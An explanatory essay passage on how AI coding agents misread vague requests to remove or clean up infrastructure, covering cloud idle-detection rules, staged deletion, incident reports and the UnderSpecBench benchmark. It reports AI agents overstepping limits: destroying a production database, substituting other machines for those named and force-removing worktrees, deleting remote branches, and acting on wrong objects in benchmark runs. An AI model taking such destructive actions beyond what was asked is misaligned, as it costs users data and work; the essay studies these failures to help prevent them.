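Earlier turns in the conversation come next. They are recent, come from the same person, and establish the topic, which in Nunberg's account narrows what a name can refer to. If the user wrote ten minutes ago that the other team takes over on Monday, the agent hardly needs another clue. But a long session may cover several tasks, and what the user wrote about one database may not apply to another.

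A ticket, the written request in a team's tracking system, is more likely than a chat message to give the reason for the work. It is a slightly weaker clue, though, because someone other than the requester may have written it weeks ago, before plans changed. If a team follows Sourcegraph's practice of linking to the ticket from the pull request, an agent can find the tickets behind earlier removals and see what the people who wrote them wanted.

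The repository's conventions show what the team usually means, which may not be what this user means today. Conventions can also vary with what is being removed. Gruntwork's procedure for deleting a module relies on the pipeline to destroy it. But when engineers remove a cloud account, Gruntwork tells them to delete the account's folders with a commit message that stops the pipeline from running, and to check that no plan appears. An agent that looked only at the deleted folders could not tell these changes apart.

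Even within one organisation, repositories can differ in whether deleting configuration comes before or after the infrastructure is destroyed. Cambridge's engineers delete a CI runner's entry first, then apply the change to destroy the runner. For a product's GitLab projects, they run the destroy command first and delete the folder afterwards, so the projects are already gone when colleagues review the pull request. A request to "delete the folder" there means tidying up after the destruction, whereas deleting a runner's entry causes the runner to be destroyed when the change is applied.

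Deletion protection is a useful clue if the agent checks its history. Cambridge's guide warns that a database created from the university's template will probably have `deletion_protection` set to true, and tells engineers to set it to false and apply that change before destroying the database. A setting that came with the template reveals little about this database. If a colleague turned it off yesterday, somebody is probably preparing to destroy the database.

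Whether anything still depends on the database is the weakest clue to what the user means, but an existing dependency may be the best reason to hesitate. The other team's tests don't change what the user wants now, but the user might want something different after hearing about them.

An agent can check many of these clues just by reading. It can reread the conversation, open the ticket if it has access, and search the repository for the pipeline's script, written procedures and past removals. HashiCorp lists several helpful commands that don't change the live system. Besides `terraform plan` and `terraform state list`, they include `terraform show`, which displays the resources' current settings, and `terraform graph`, which produces a diagram of the dependencies between resources.

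These commands would reveal an application server in the same configuration that reads the database's address. They would not reveal the other team if its programs connect from outside that configuration. Finding those connections takes other methods, and HashiCorp's advice to notify everyone affected relies on people rather than commands. An agent also can't read the user's purpose if nobody wrote it down.

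Suppose the ticket reads "Project over, stop paying for staging", every past removal in the repository destroyed something, and the plan shows no other resource that uses the database. An agent could reasonably conclude that the user wants the database destroyed, and it would probably be right, but the other team would still lose its test data if the agent went ahead.

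## What does "clean up unused resources" ask for?

An agent asked to "clean up unused resources" has to decide which resources count as unused and then what cleaning up should do to each of them. A request to remove the staging database at least specifies which resource to act on.

"Clean up" can mean several things even to a single cloud provider. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says its Compute Optimizer tool finds resources with little activity and may recommend deleting them, scaling them down, turning them off, or taking a snapshot (a copy of their data) before deleting them. If nobody has read or written a table in AWS's DynamoDB database service for 14 days, AWS suggests checking whether anyone needs it and considering a cheaper capacity setting, but doesn't suggest deleting it. A Terraform user may only mean removing old records from the state, which is Terraform's record of the infrastructure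 it manages.

### Unused, idle, orphaned and unmanaged

A resource is unused if nobody needs it any more. AWS gives the example of a database from a pilot project that has ended. Metrics can't show whether anyone needs a resource, because that depends on people's plans.

An idle resource has shown little or no activity over some period. If the other team runs its tests only before a release, the staging database is idle for weeks at a time and still needed. An unused server usually shows some activity, because monitoring programs keep using its processor and network. Google Cloud's *Idle VM recommendations overview* explains that the default thresholds allow for this, so a server still counts as idle if monitoring causes most of its load.

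The staging database would be orphaned if the other team never completed the handover. "Unmanaged" is broader and covers every live resource outside Terraform, including a database that a team runs by hand and customers use every day. *Removing Existing Resources from State*, a guide for Terraform users, mentions teams that manage resources by hand through the provider's web console.

A resource missing from the state file may still be in daily use. If an agent lists everything in the cloud account and removes what is in the state file, it gets a list of resources that the file doesn't track. When two teams share an account but keep separate state files, that list includes everything the other team runs.

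Users don't distinguish between these words either. In Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* (2025), an engineer uses "orphaned, or underutilized, resources" to mean servers whose workload is so small that it could move to a smaller machine. Someone who asks an agent to delete the orphaned servers might mean machines like these, which still do some work.

### What each kind of evidence misses

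Traffic and connection metrics are the most direct evidence of use, but they cover only the period and activity somebody chose to measure. Google Cloud's tool considers processor and network use. A program that holds data in memory and waits for a rare request would show little of either.

The date of last access shows when somebody last logged in, connected or opened a file, but it doesn't reliably show whether something is still needed. People deliberately keep some things they rarely touch, such as old backups, and a nightly virus scan may count as access and make an abandoned file appear to be in use.

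Dependencies show what deleting a resource would break. A disk attached to a running server is probably in use, as is a database whose address appears in another configuration block. But a script may connect to a resource only when it needs it, so a resource with no visible dependencies may still be in use.

An agent can use an ownership tag to find the person or team to ask about a resource, but not to determine whether anyone uses it. Tags also go out of date when people change jobs, and some resources have no owner on record. A Microsoft engineer recalls that his company "didn't always know who owned a server".

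A bill is good evidence of use when the provider charges per request, because those charges stop when the requests do. A server with a fixed hourly price costs the same whether a thousand people use it or none. Bills can also mislead a user who wants to save money. AWS warns that if the company has committed in advance to paying for a certain amount of capacity, removing a resource might not reduce the bill until the commitment expires.

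### How the providers' tools identify idle resources

The large providers combine some of this evidence into automatic recommendations. Microsoft's *Optimize virtual machine (VM) or virtual machine scale set (VMSS) spend* describes the rules of Azure Advisor, the tool for Microsoft's cloud. (A virtual machine is a server simulated in software.) Google Cloud's *Viewing and applying idle resources recommendations*, in a copy from 2024, covers resources no longer attached to anything. AWS's rules differ by resource type.

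| Resource | Counts as idle if | Observation period | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS virtual machine | Peak processor use is below 5% and network traffic is under 5 MB a day | 14 days | Terminate or consolidate |
| AWS DocumentDB database | It has no connections | 14 days | Stop for up to 7 days, or take a snapshot and delete |
| AWS WorkSpaces virtual desktop | No user connects | 63 days | Delete if the user no longer needs it |
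| AWS disk | It isn't attached to a server | 32 days | Take a snapshot and delete |
| Azure virtual machine | Processor use is below 3% at the 95th percentile and at most 2% over the last three days, and outbound network use is below 2% | 7 days, adjustable up to 90 | Shut down |
| Google Cloud virtual machine | Processor and network use are below preset thresholds, which the overview doesn't give | 14 days, adjustable down to 1 | Stop |
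| Google Cloud unattached resource | It isn't attached to a virtual machine or other resource | 15 days | Depends on the resource |

The same server can be idle under one of these rules but not another. If its processor use stays at 4% and it sends almost no data, it is idle by AWS's rule but not by Azure's. If it last ran a job ten days ago, it may be idle by Azure's default rule but not by AWS's. Microsoft describes the machines it recommends shutting down as not used "at all", although the thresholds allow some work.

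All of these tools measure idleness, and according to most of the advice that comes with them, the user should find out whether an idle resource is still needed. Each of AWS's six recommendations from June 2026 begins with a check that the resource is no longer needed.

### Four resources that look unused

The hardest case for these tools is a standby for disaster recovery, which does nothing until something else fails. AWS's tool also covers NAT gateways, which let machines in a private network reach the internet. It recommends removing a gateway only if it has had no traffic for 32 days and isn't in any route table, which lists where a network sends traffic. In February, AWS (2026) added this check to another of its tools, Trusted Advisor, to avoid flagging backups.

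But some organisations have a script that adds the backup gateway to the route table only when the main one fails. Until then, the backup gateway has no traffic and no route, and AWS says it looks unused to automated detection. AWS calls manual verification "essential" before removing a flagged gateway.

A short observation period will usually miss a job that runs once a quarter. Suppose a server produces a report on one day in every 91 and does nothing on the others. A check of the last 14 days of activity will include the report if it is run on one of 14 days in the 91, and the server will look idle if it is run on any of the other 77. Checking the last 32 days reduces that to 59 days, and checking the last 63 reduces it to 28.

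AWS has lengthened some of its periods for this reason. It concedes that its original 14-day recommendations on server size "weren't relevant" for workloads with monthly or quarterly patterns. In June, AWS (2026) extended the optional 32-day period to more resource types so that the tool can account for month-end processing. For servers and databases, customers can pay for 93 days of history, which covers a full quarter, but AWS describes this as a feature for choosing the right size, and its general account of idle detection mentions 14 or 32 days. AWS also says that the 63-day period for virtual desktops avoids flagging those used quarterly, which is true only if somebody also connects between the quarterly sessions.

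A disk kept as evidence looks even more like waste. Suppose a security team detaches a disk from a hacked server and stores it for an investigation. Nobody reattaches it, because that could alter the contents. After 32 days it meets AWS's rule for unattached disks, which a customer can have the tool apply on a schedule. The tool takes a snapshot before deleting the disk and can restore the data to a new disk with a new ID. The data would survive, but the investigators would have lost the original and might have to prove that the copy matches it. Customers can restrict the deletion to certain accounts and tags, which protects the disk if somebody has tagged it properly.

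A resource that belongs to another team may be unused now but needed later. For example, a colleague may have set up servers for a launch next week. Records of past use can't show that the launch is planned, but the owner would know about it. Microsoft lists machines prepared for upcoming traffic or disaster recovery among the cases where its advice may not apply.

### Removing a resource in stages

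Because the evidence is incomplete, operations teams often remove resources in stages, so that someone has a chance to object. A well-known early example is Janitor Monkey, a program that Netflix (2011) introduced to find and remove unused resources in its cloud.

Netflix released the code for its cleanup tool, Janitor Monkey, in January 2013. The tool had separate rules for servers, disks, disk snapshots, and groups of servers that grow and shrink with demand, according to Dice Insights' *Netflix Open-Sources ‘Janitor Monkey’ AWS Cleanup Tool* (2013). A disk became a candidate for deletion after 30 days unattached to a server.

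Janitor Monkey then emailed the owner, who could delete the resource at once or mark it as an exception. According to Computerworld's *Netflix open sources Janitor Monkey*, the program deleted the resource after two days if the owner did neither, and it kept a log of its work. A version packaged by the software company Mirantis scanned only on weekdays by default, according to Mirantis' *Configure the scanning schedule*. That makes it more likely that somebody is at work to notice a mistake.

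Netflix said the program had deleted more than 5,000 resources in a year from its production and test systems. The announcement, as these outlets reported it, gave no count of wrong deletions, so the figure shows that the method worked at scale but not how accurate it was. Two days is also short notice, and an owner on holiday would miss the email. Cloud Custodian's *Comparisons*, which promotes a rival tool, objects that many of the rules were too specific to Netflix. For example, a company that keeps detached disks as evidence would need a different rule from Netflix's 30-day one.

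Janitor Monkey depended on knowing the owner. Nearly a decade ago, when Microsoft was moving from its own data centres to the cloud, it had servers whose owners it didn't know. Its engineers used what they called a scream test, in which they switched a server off and waited to see whether anyone complained. They had expected to find only a few unused machines, but about 15% were unused.

Accounts of the test differ on how careful it was. One of its leaders says that the engineers "essentially just turned them off". *Microsoft uses a scream test to silence its unused servers* (2022), a repost of an earlier Microsoft article, describes more preparation. The engineers identified servers with processor use of 0–2% around the clock, looked for a recorded owner, and in some cases worked with that owner to retire the machine. Microsoft now calls the test crude and reviews its machines every six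 months instead.

A lack of complaints after a shutdown is weak evidence that a resource is unused if people need it only rarely. Nobody would miss the quarterly report server in the middle of a quarter, or the standby until the main system failed, when the complaint would come too late. Microsoft's engineers also found machines that people needed for only a few days a month or at busy times of year. They set those to run only when needed, which cut the waste without deleting anything.

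Put together, these practices give six stages, each of which catches a different kind of mistake:

1. Listing the candidates changes nothing, so the requester can strike out the obvious mistakes at no risk.
2. Tagging each candidate with a planned deletion date warns colleagues who never saw the list. If Terraform manages the resource's tags, the new tag has to go into the configuration, or the next apply may remove it.
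3. Notifying the owner brings in what the metrics can't show, such as a launch next week or an investigation.
4. Waiting gives the owner time to answer and a rare job time to run. A wait of a full quarter would catch the report server. The agent should also check again at the end, because somebody may have started using the resource in the meantime.
5. Switching the resource off finds users whom nobody recorded, while the data stay in place and a restart undoes the change.
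6. Deleting ends the remaining cost and security risk. A snapshot taken beforehand keeps the data, at a lower cost than the running resource.

Some resources can't go through all six. A disk can't be switched off, so its owner's answer matters more. Under AWS's advice, a DocumentDB database can be stopped for up to seven days, which is too short to reveal someone who uses it once a month.

### An agent finds twelve candidates

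Suppose the user at the example company types "clean up unused resources in staging". The agent searches the cloud account, compares it with the state file, reads 90 days of metrics and finds twelve candidates.

| Candidate | What the agent finds | What it can do now | What an owner has to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three test servers | The user created them for a feature that the team finished 40 days ago. They have had no logins since, and nothing refers to them | Switch them off and report it | That the team wants them deleted |
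| The staging database | No connections for 20 days. Earlier logins came from an account outside the user's team | Report it | Whether the other team still needs it |
| Two unattached disks | Nobody has attached them for 50 days, and they have no owner tag | Report them and look for an owner | What they contain and why somebody kept them |
| A NAT gateway | No traffic and no route | Report it | Whether a recovery script uses it |
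| A server named "quarter-end" | Its last activity was 60 days ago | Report it | When it next has to run |
| A server tagged with the data team's name | Almost no processor use for 30 days | Report it | Whether the data team has plans for it |
| A virtual desktop | No connections for 70 days, and its user was a contractor | Report it | That the contractor has left and no files are needed |
| Two databases missing from the state | Programs connect to them every day | Take them off the list and report them as unmanaged | Who runs them |

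The agent can safely switch off only the three test servers. The requester created them, they are in staging, and a restart would bring them back within minutes. The agent should first check where their data is stored, because some virtual machines keep data on a disk inside the provider's host and can lose it when they stop. Google Cloud doesn't make idle recommendations for standalone machines with such disks, though it doesn't say why.

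The staging database shows why a low connection count isn't enough to establish that a resource is unused. Switching it off would leave the 200 GB of data intact, but the other team's tests would fail at the next release. The old logins are the only sign that the team uses the database, and an agent that read just 14 days of metrics would have missed them.

For each candidate, the report to the user should give the evidence, the period the evidence covers, the monthly cost and the likely owner. It should also state what the agent couldn't check. It should say "no connections in 90 days" rather than "unused", so that a colleague can see how the agent reached its conclusion and weigh the evidence.

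If nobody misses the three test servers and the user confirms the deletion, the agent still has to remove them through the configuration, or the next apply would recreate them.

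## What has happened when such requests were misread?

Published accounts of bad removals describe three kinds of error. An agent or a person may remove the wrong object, such as another team's database. They may work on the wrong layer, for example by destroying a database when the requester only wanted its code deleted. Or they may remove something too thoroughly, permanently erasing what the requester expected to be able to restore. Some of the worst cases combine two of these errors.

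### The right operation on the wrong object

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer behind the online course platform DataTalks.Club, asked Claude Code to delete some duplicate cloud resources. By about 11 pm the agent had destroyed the production platform. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

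Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS and had added it to the Terraform configuration that already managed the course platform. Claude Code had advised him to keep the two apart, but sharing a private network saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to create everything from scratch. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the apply, but Terraform had already created some of them.

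He then told the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to work out which resources were new and delete only those. This instruction clearly specified both the operation and the resources it applied to. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and started deleting them.

Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the older one, which described the production platform. Grigorev didn't notice. When the agent couldn't finish the deletions with the AWS tool, it wrote that it would run `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the resources. He found this logical and let it continue.

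The agent's reasoning would have been sound before the older state file replaced the newer one, which listed only what the interrupted apply had created. After the swap, the same command deleted the production database, the private network, the application servers and the load balancers. It would have left any remaining duplicates in place, because the older file couldn't have listed them.

The deleted database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev could no longer see AWS's automated snapshots of it in his account either. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his AWS bill, and within an hour AWS's staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table of course answers in the restored database had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev writes that without the snapshot, the data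 from older courses would have been lost permanently.

Grigorev concludes, "This incident was my fault." He had let the agent run Terraform's plan, apply and destroy commands, and had relied on backups without fully testing whether he could restore them. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the production platform was in danger only once the missing state file came back.

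The agent needed to ask Grigorev about the list of resources that `terraform plan -destroy` would have printed: "This includes the production database. Should I delete it?" Asking "Do you want me to delete the duplicates?" wouldn't have helped, because he would have said yes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the GPT-5.6 models, describes a more direct substitution that happened inside the company. A user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the report. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, couldn't find those names in one namespace, a section of a system with its own set of names. It chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It then killed the processes running on them and force-removed their worktrees, which are extra working copies of a code project.

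The model stopped after the user objected, and acknowledged that machine 6 may have held uncommitted work (changes not yet saved to the project's history). OpenAI's summary, which comes from an automated monitor, doesn't mention any recovery. The machine numbers also look like stand-ins for real names, so a reader can't judge how closely the names of the substituted machines resembled the ones the user gave.

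The three machines could have been missing because somebody had already deleted them, they were in another namespace, or the user had mistyped their names. Looking for other machines would have been justified only if the names were mistyped, and then the user would have had to say which ones they meant. The agent should have asked, "I can't find machines 1, 2 and 3 here. Could they be somewhere else, or are they already gone?"

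OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding work to a mix of eagerness to finish the task and reading instructions too permissively, so that the model treats anything not explicitly prohibited as allowed. Removal requests are especially vulnerable to this misreading because a user who approves deleting three named machines won't usually list all the machines that should stay.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misread the request "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic points out that the job might have belonged to somebody else.

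When a request doesn't name the objects to remove, the agent has to choose them. *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) describes such a case. Gaubert had asked Claude Code to remove one stale worktree, whose folder was already missing from his disk. The agent removed it, mentioned that he had about 30 others, and asked, "Want me to clean up and remove the ones you don't need anymore?" Gaubert answered, "Yeah go ahead," expecting the agent to work out which worktrees were stale and perhaps show him a list.

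The agent ran a loop that removed all 29 remaining worktrees. Git, the version-control program that manages them, normally won't remove a worktree with uncommitted changes, but the agent added the `--force` option, which overrides that protection. It had needed the option for the stale worktree and kept it for the rest. Gaubert's committed work survived, but he permanently lost several half-finished features. Claude Code had shown him the command before running it, and he had approved it without reading it properly.

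Gaubert writes that the agent took his words literally and that he was the one who didn't mean what he said. That seems too generous to the agent. It had offered to remove only the worktrees he no longer needed, but its loop didn't check which ones those were. Either he or the agent could have prevented the loss by asking "Which ones?" Even without asking, the agent could have protected every worktree with uncommitted changes by leaving out `--force`.

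People make this mistake too. On 14 February 2024, engineers at Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, carried out a planned deletion of "unused and legacy" domain names, which its services used to connect to one another. According to Atlassian (2024), they also deleted names that were still active, which disrupted its products for cloud customers in every region. The disruption lasted two hours and 58 minutes, until they rolled back the change. Checking which names the services still used would have served the same purpose as Gaubert's question, "Which ones?"

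### The wrong layer

Anthropic's internal log of mistakes by its agents includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches. A branch is a separate line of work in a code project. Developers using Git usually have local branches on their own computers, while the team shares remote branches on a server. A local branch and its remote counterpart often have the same name, as the staging database and its code do.

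In Anthropic's published version of the case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by a name pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches on their own computer. Deleting remote branches removes them for the whole team.

Anthropic doesn't report how many branches the agent deleted, whether anyone lost work, or whether the team restored anything. It calls the action irreversible, but a colleague who still has a copy of a deleted branch can usually push it back to the server. The damage therefore depends on who has copies, which an agent that sees only the server can't easily find out.

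The most useful question would have been whether the user meant only the branches on their computer or also the shared ones on the server. The user would also have had to explain whether "old" meant branches already merged into the main version or branches nobody had touched for months. An untouched branch may contain the only copy of an unfinished feature.

If the user was tidying their own workspace, they probably meant the local branches, and deleting only those would have affected nobody else. But a team lead preparing a project for handover might use the same words and mean the branches on the server. Anthropic's article introduces a second model that checks an agent's commands before they run. That model's instructions treat a request to clean up branches as too vague to authorise deleting a batch of them.

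### The wrong object and the wrong degree

Atlassian's outage of April 2022, which involved no AI, began when one team asked another to remove an old app, Insight – Asset Management, from customers' sites. Atlassian no longer needed the standalone app because it had built the app's functions into one of its main products. A site contains all the Atlassian products that a customer uses at one web address.

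Atlassian's post-incident review (2022) explains that the requesting team supplied the IDs of entire sites instead of the IDs of the app's installations. The deletion interface accepted both kinds and deleted whichever app or site the ID belonged to, without warning which it was about to delete. Between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC on 5 April, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

Several checks had failed to catch the mistake. Colleagues who reviewed the script concentrated on which interface it called and how, and didn't check what the IDs referred to. A test in staging couldn't reveal the problem because those IDs didn't exist there. A first run in production, on 30 sites, removed only the app, as intended, because the team had obtained the IDs for those sites before the misunderstanding.

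Atlassian's monitoring didn't raise an alarm either, because the script deleted the sites through a standard process. A customer reported a problem at 07:46, 15 minutes before the script finished, but Atlassian didn't start its major incident process until 08:17.

The script also ran in the wrong mode. The review attributes the outage to the IDs and the missing warnings, but Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, had described this mistake in an earlier letter. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* quotes him as writing that the script ran with "the wrong execution mode and the wrong list of IDs". The script could mark data for deletion, which left it recoverable, or delete it permanently. According to the passage that TechRadar (2022) quotes, the first mode was for everyday work and the second for when compliance rules required erasure.

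Viswanath wrote that Atlassian needed to "deactivate" the old app, while the company's review uses "delete". In Atlassian's systems, "deactivation" applies to a product or an app, and "destruction" means deleting a customer's whole tenant, its account on the shared platform. Neither Viswanath nor the review quotes the original request, so it isn't clear which verb the two teams used with each other.

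Either error alone would probably have done much less harm. If the script had run with the wrong IDs in the recoverable mode, customers would still have lost access, but Atlassian could presumably have restored the sites much faster. Permanent deletion with the right IDs would have erased only an app that the company wanted to remove.

Atlassian had backups of the deleted sites, but it had never automated restoring hundreds of customers at once. Each of its data stores also held data for customers whose sites were still running, so engineers had to extract the missing customers' data piece by piece. Their first method created a new site for every deleted one. It had about 70 steps and took around 48 hours for each batch. At that pace, the full recovery would have taken three weeks. A second method reused the old IDs, which removed more than half of the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours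 per site.

The last customers regained access on 18 April, and some had lost access for up to 14 days. Atlassian states that no customer lost more than five minutes of data. For 57 customers, engineers had first restored some databases from an earlier point and had to recover the remaining data afterwards. The script had also deleted site addresses and administrators' contact details, so most of the affected customers couldn't use the normal support form, and Atlassian had trouble reaching them.

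The team that ran the script could have prevented this by asking, "These IDs belong to whole sites. Do you want to delete the sites, or only the app?" Asking whether the deletion had to be permanent would have limited the damage even if the wrong IDs had gone through. The interface could also have required confirmation of the type of deletion, which wouldn't have relied on anyone noticing the mix-up. By August, Atlassian (2022) had reduced the number of services that could delete sites and begun to introduce delayed deletion.

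### What publicised failures can't show about frequency

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post for the hosting provider Railway, that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated and "wasn't told to delete a database". Asking what "remove" meant could not have prevented the deletion, because nobody had asked the agent to remove anything.

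Public lists of incidents don't always preserve that difference. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is labeled "AI generated", attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task and reports "significant data loss". But Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The AI Incident Database, a separate list, mentions the recovery. Someone relying on the OECD entry alone could easily count this case as a misread removal request, though nobody had requested a removal, and wrongly record a permanent loss.

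Companies and journalists may also disagree about whether AI caused a failure. Nolan reports that Amazon linked only one of a series of recent outages to AI, and denied that AI caused even that one. CNBC and the Financial Times had seen internal documents that originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor. Estimates of an incident's size can also change. Early reports of Atlassian's outage gave the company's estimate at the time of about 400 affected customers, but the final count was nearly twice that.

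Even a perfectly accurate list wouldn't give a failure rate, because that also requires the number of removal requests that agents carried out correctly. None of the accounts above includes that number. For the same reason, Atlassian's outage doesn't show that people are more dangerous than agents, although it affected far more customers than Grigorev's mistake did.

The people who publish these cases also select them for a purpose. Anthropic adapted its examples from its internal log to illustrate a feature designed to block such actions. Railway used the PocketOS deletion to explain its own safeguards, and Gaubert's account appears on the blog of Mergify, a company that sells tools to developers. These accounts may well be accurate, but cases that teach a clear lesson are more likely to be published.

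AI companies can see many more sessions than the public can, but their collections also have gaps. For one test, Anthropic gathered 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. An employee had refused each action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the collection leaves out any that nobody noticed. OpenAI's example comes from its own staff, who often run the model at its highest reasoning settings. OpenAI suspects these settings make the model more persistent, and warns that its internal results don't directly measure what happens outside the company.

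Nearly all of these cases involve removing too much, which causes outages and missing work that people notice quickly. If an agent stops managing a database but leaves it running when the user wanted it destroyed, the only immediate sign is a bill that doesn't fall. That mistake is unlikely to reach Fortune or an incident list, so the published cases would look much the same even if removing too little were the more common mistake.

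## How often do AI agents guess instead of asking?

Researchers can measure failure rates in experiments, but not from collections of incidents, because in an experiment they write the requests and record every outcome. UnderSpecBench, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues, measures what coding agents do when an instruction omits information they need. It is the closest published test to the request about the staging database.

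### One task in 32 wordings

UnderSpecBench has 69 families of software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, removing a worktree, clearing a build cache and rolling back a release. Ji and colleagues based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. For each family, they wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand and produced 31 variants by swapping phrases in and out, which makes 2,208 prompts.

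The wordings vary in three ways. Clarity of intent has four levels, from a full statement of the action to a vague request with no context and a hint that the system is in production. Certainty of target also has four levels, from an object's full, unique name to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects. Blast radius has two levels, a contained system and a shared one where a mistake would spread to other people and couldn't be undone.

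The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same across all 32 wordings, so any consistent difference in behaviour comes from the wording. Each run uses an isolated container with real copies of light tools such as Git, and imitations of services too heavy to install.

The agents ran with permission prompts off, so nobody approved their commands. This setup is somewhat realistic, because Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure that Ji and colleagues cite.

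A program scores each run by comparing the environment before and after. The run is a safe success if the agent performed the intended action on the intended object and did nothing more. The agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object, or if it used a broader or more destructive operation than the task needed. If the agent changed nothing, a language model classifies its last message as a question, a refusal, or some other kind of stop, such as stopping after a dry run.

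### More than half of the actions overstepped

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and an agent program, the software that runs the model's commands. The table's figures are percentages of all runs, except in the column that covers only runs in which the agent acted.

| Agent program and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, acted runs only | Asked a question |
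|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 67.8 | 31.8 |

Agents violated at least one boundary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives the second range without that condition, which is stated in the introduction.

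How clearly the instruction identified the target made the biggest difference. When the instruction gave the object's full name, 67.9% of the agents' actions were safe successes. When the target was vaguest, 8.6% were safe successes and 75.1% changed a wrong object. Part of this drop comes from the benchmark's design. It counts a single object as correct even when the wording no longer identifies it, so an agent that acts on "the old one" can succeed only by luck.

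The agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest target, compared with 70.9% when they had a full name. Given the 8.6% success rate, they acted and overstepped in about 54% of all runs with the vaguest target. These pooled figures are weighted towards DeepSeek-v4, which acted the most.

Unclear intent did less harm. Safe successes fell from 50.9% of actions when the intent was clearest to 29.4% when it was vaguest. Ji and colleagues conclude that an agent can often recover from a vague verb if it knows which object the user means.

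Blast radius had little effect on whether the agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. Refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. This may be partly because only the wording of the instruction changed, so an agent that inspected its surroundings would have found the same test system in both cases. But inspection doesn't always reveal who else a mistake would affect, such as another team that uses the staging database.

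### Did the agents that asked more make fewer mistakes?

How often an agent asks depends partly on the model and partly on the agent program. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of runs under OpenCode and 44.5% under Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex program as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user questions, and they recommend choosing a program that has one.

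The paper's own results give reason to doubt that asking more often is enough. When Codex-5.1-mini ran in Codex instead of OpenCode, its rate of asking questions rose by about 21 percentage points, but it overstepped in almost the same share of runs (32.6% against 32.2%). Safe successes fell by about ten points, and dry runs and similar stops fell by seven. The extra questions therefore seem to have replaced correct actions and harmless stops rather than wrong guesses.

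UnderSpecBench doesn't count a run that ends in a question as a success, so it can't show what the agent would have done with an answer. A good question might have led to a safe success one message later. Ji and colleagues list giving credit for such questions as a next step for the benchmark.

### Why agents ask "which one?" more readily than "do what?"

The result most relevant to "remove" requests is that the agents asked more often at each step as the target became less certain. Unclear intent had a less consistent effect. In Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, the share of runs with a question rose from 30.2% at the clearest level of intent to 33.9% and then 63.1%, but fell to 49.6% at the vaguest.

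Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the agent has a question somebody could answer. If the user says "delete the old branch" and the agent finds four old branches, it can ask which one. When the user's intent is very vague, the agent has nothing concrete to ask about, so it guesses or stops. A large blast radius signals danger, but there is no missing fact for the user to supply.

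The staging database doesn't fit well with the explanation that agents ask whenever they can think of an answerable question. The company has only one staging database, so only the action is unclear, and the agent could easily ask whether the database should keep running. A yes would rule out destroying it, and a no would mean the user wants it gone or at least switched off. If the explanation were right, agents would ask about this request as readily as about the four branches.

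Agents may not think to ask which operation the user means, though. On this view, they ask about objects because command output shows them the options, but they would have to work out the three meanings of "remove" themselves. A command that lists branches prints all four candidates. `terraform state list` would show exactly one staging database, which could make the request look complete. We can't tell from UnderSpecBench which explanation is right.

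The study's conclusion about intent is also stronger than its figures support. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked more often at every vaguer level of intent than at the clearest one, though the increase wasn't steady. The levels also remove context and add hints that the system is in production at the same time, so they don't isolate the effect of an ambiguous verb, such as a familiar one with three precise meanings.

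### What the benchmark doesn't test

Two of the three models, Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small models whose makers also sell stronger ones. More capable models might notice more ambiguities or act more boldly, and the results don't show which. A real company also has tickets, colleagues and past changes that could settle what a user means, but the containers had little of that.

One column of the published results contains an error. By the paper's definitions, every run is a safe success, an overstep or neither, so the three rates should total 100%. They total 115.3% for Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 and also exceed 100% for the other four combinations. The figures for safe success and overstepping agree with the separately reported action rates, so the error is probably in the third category, which the table above leaves out.

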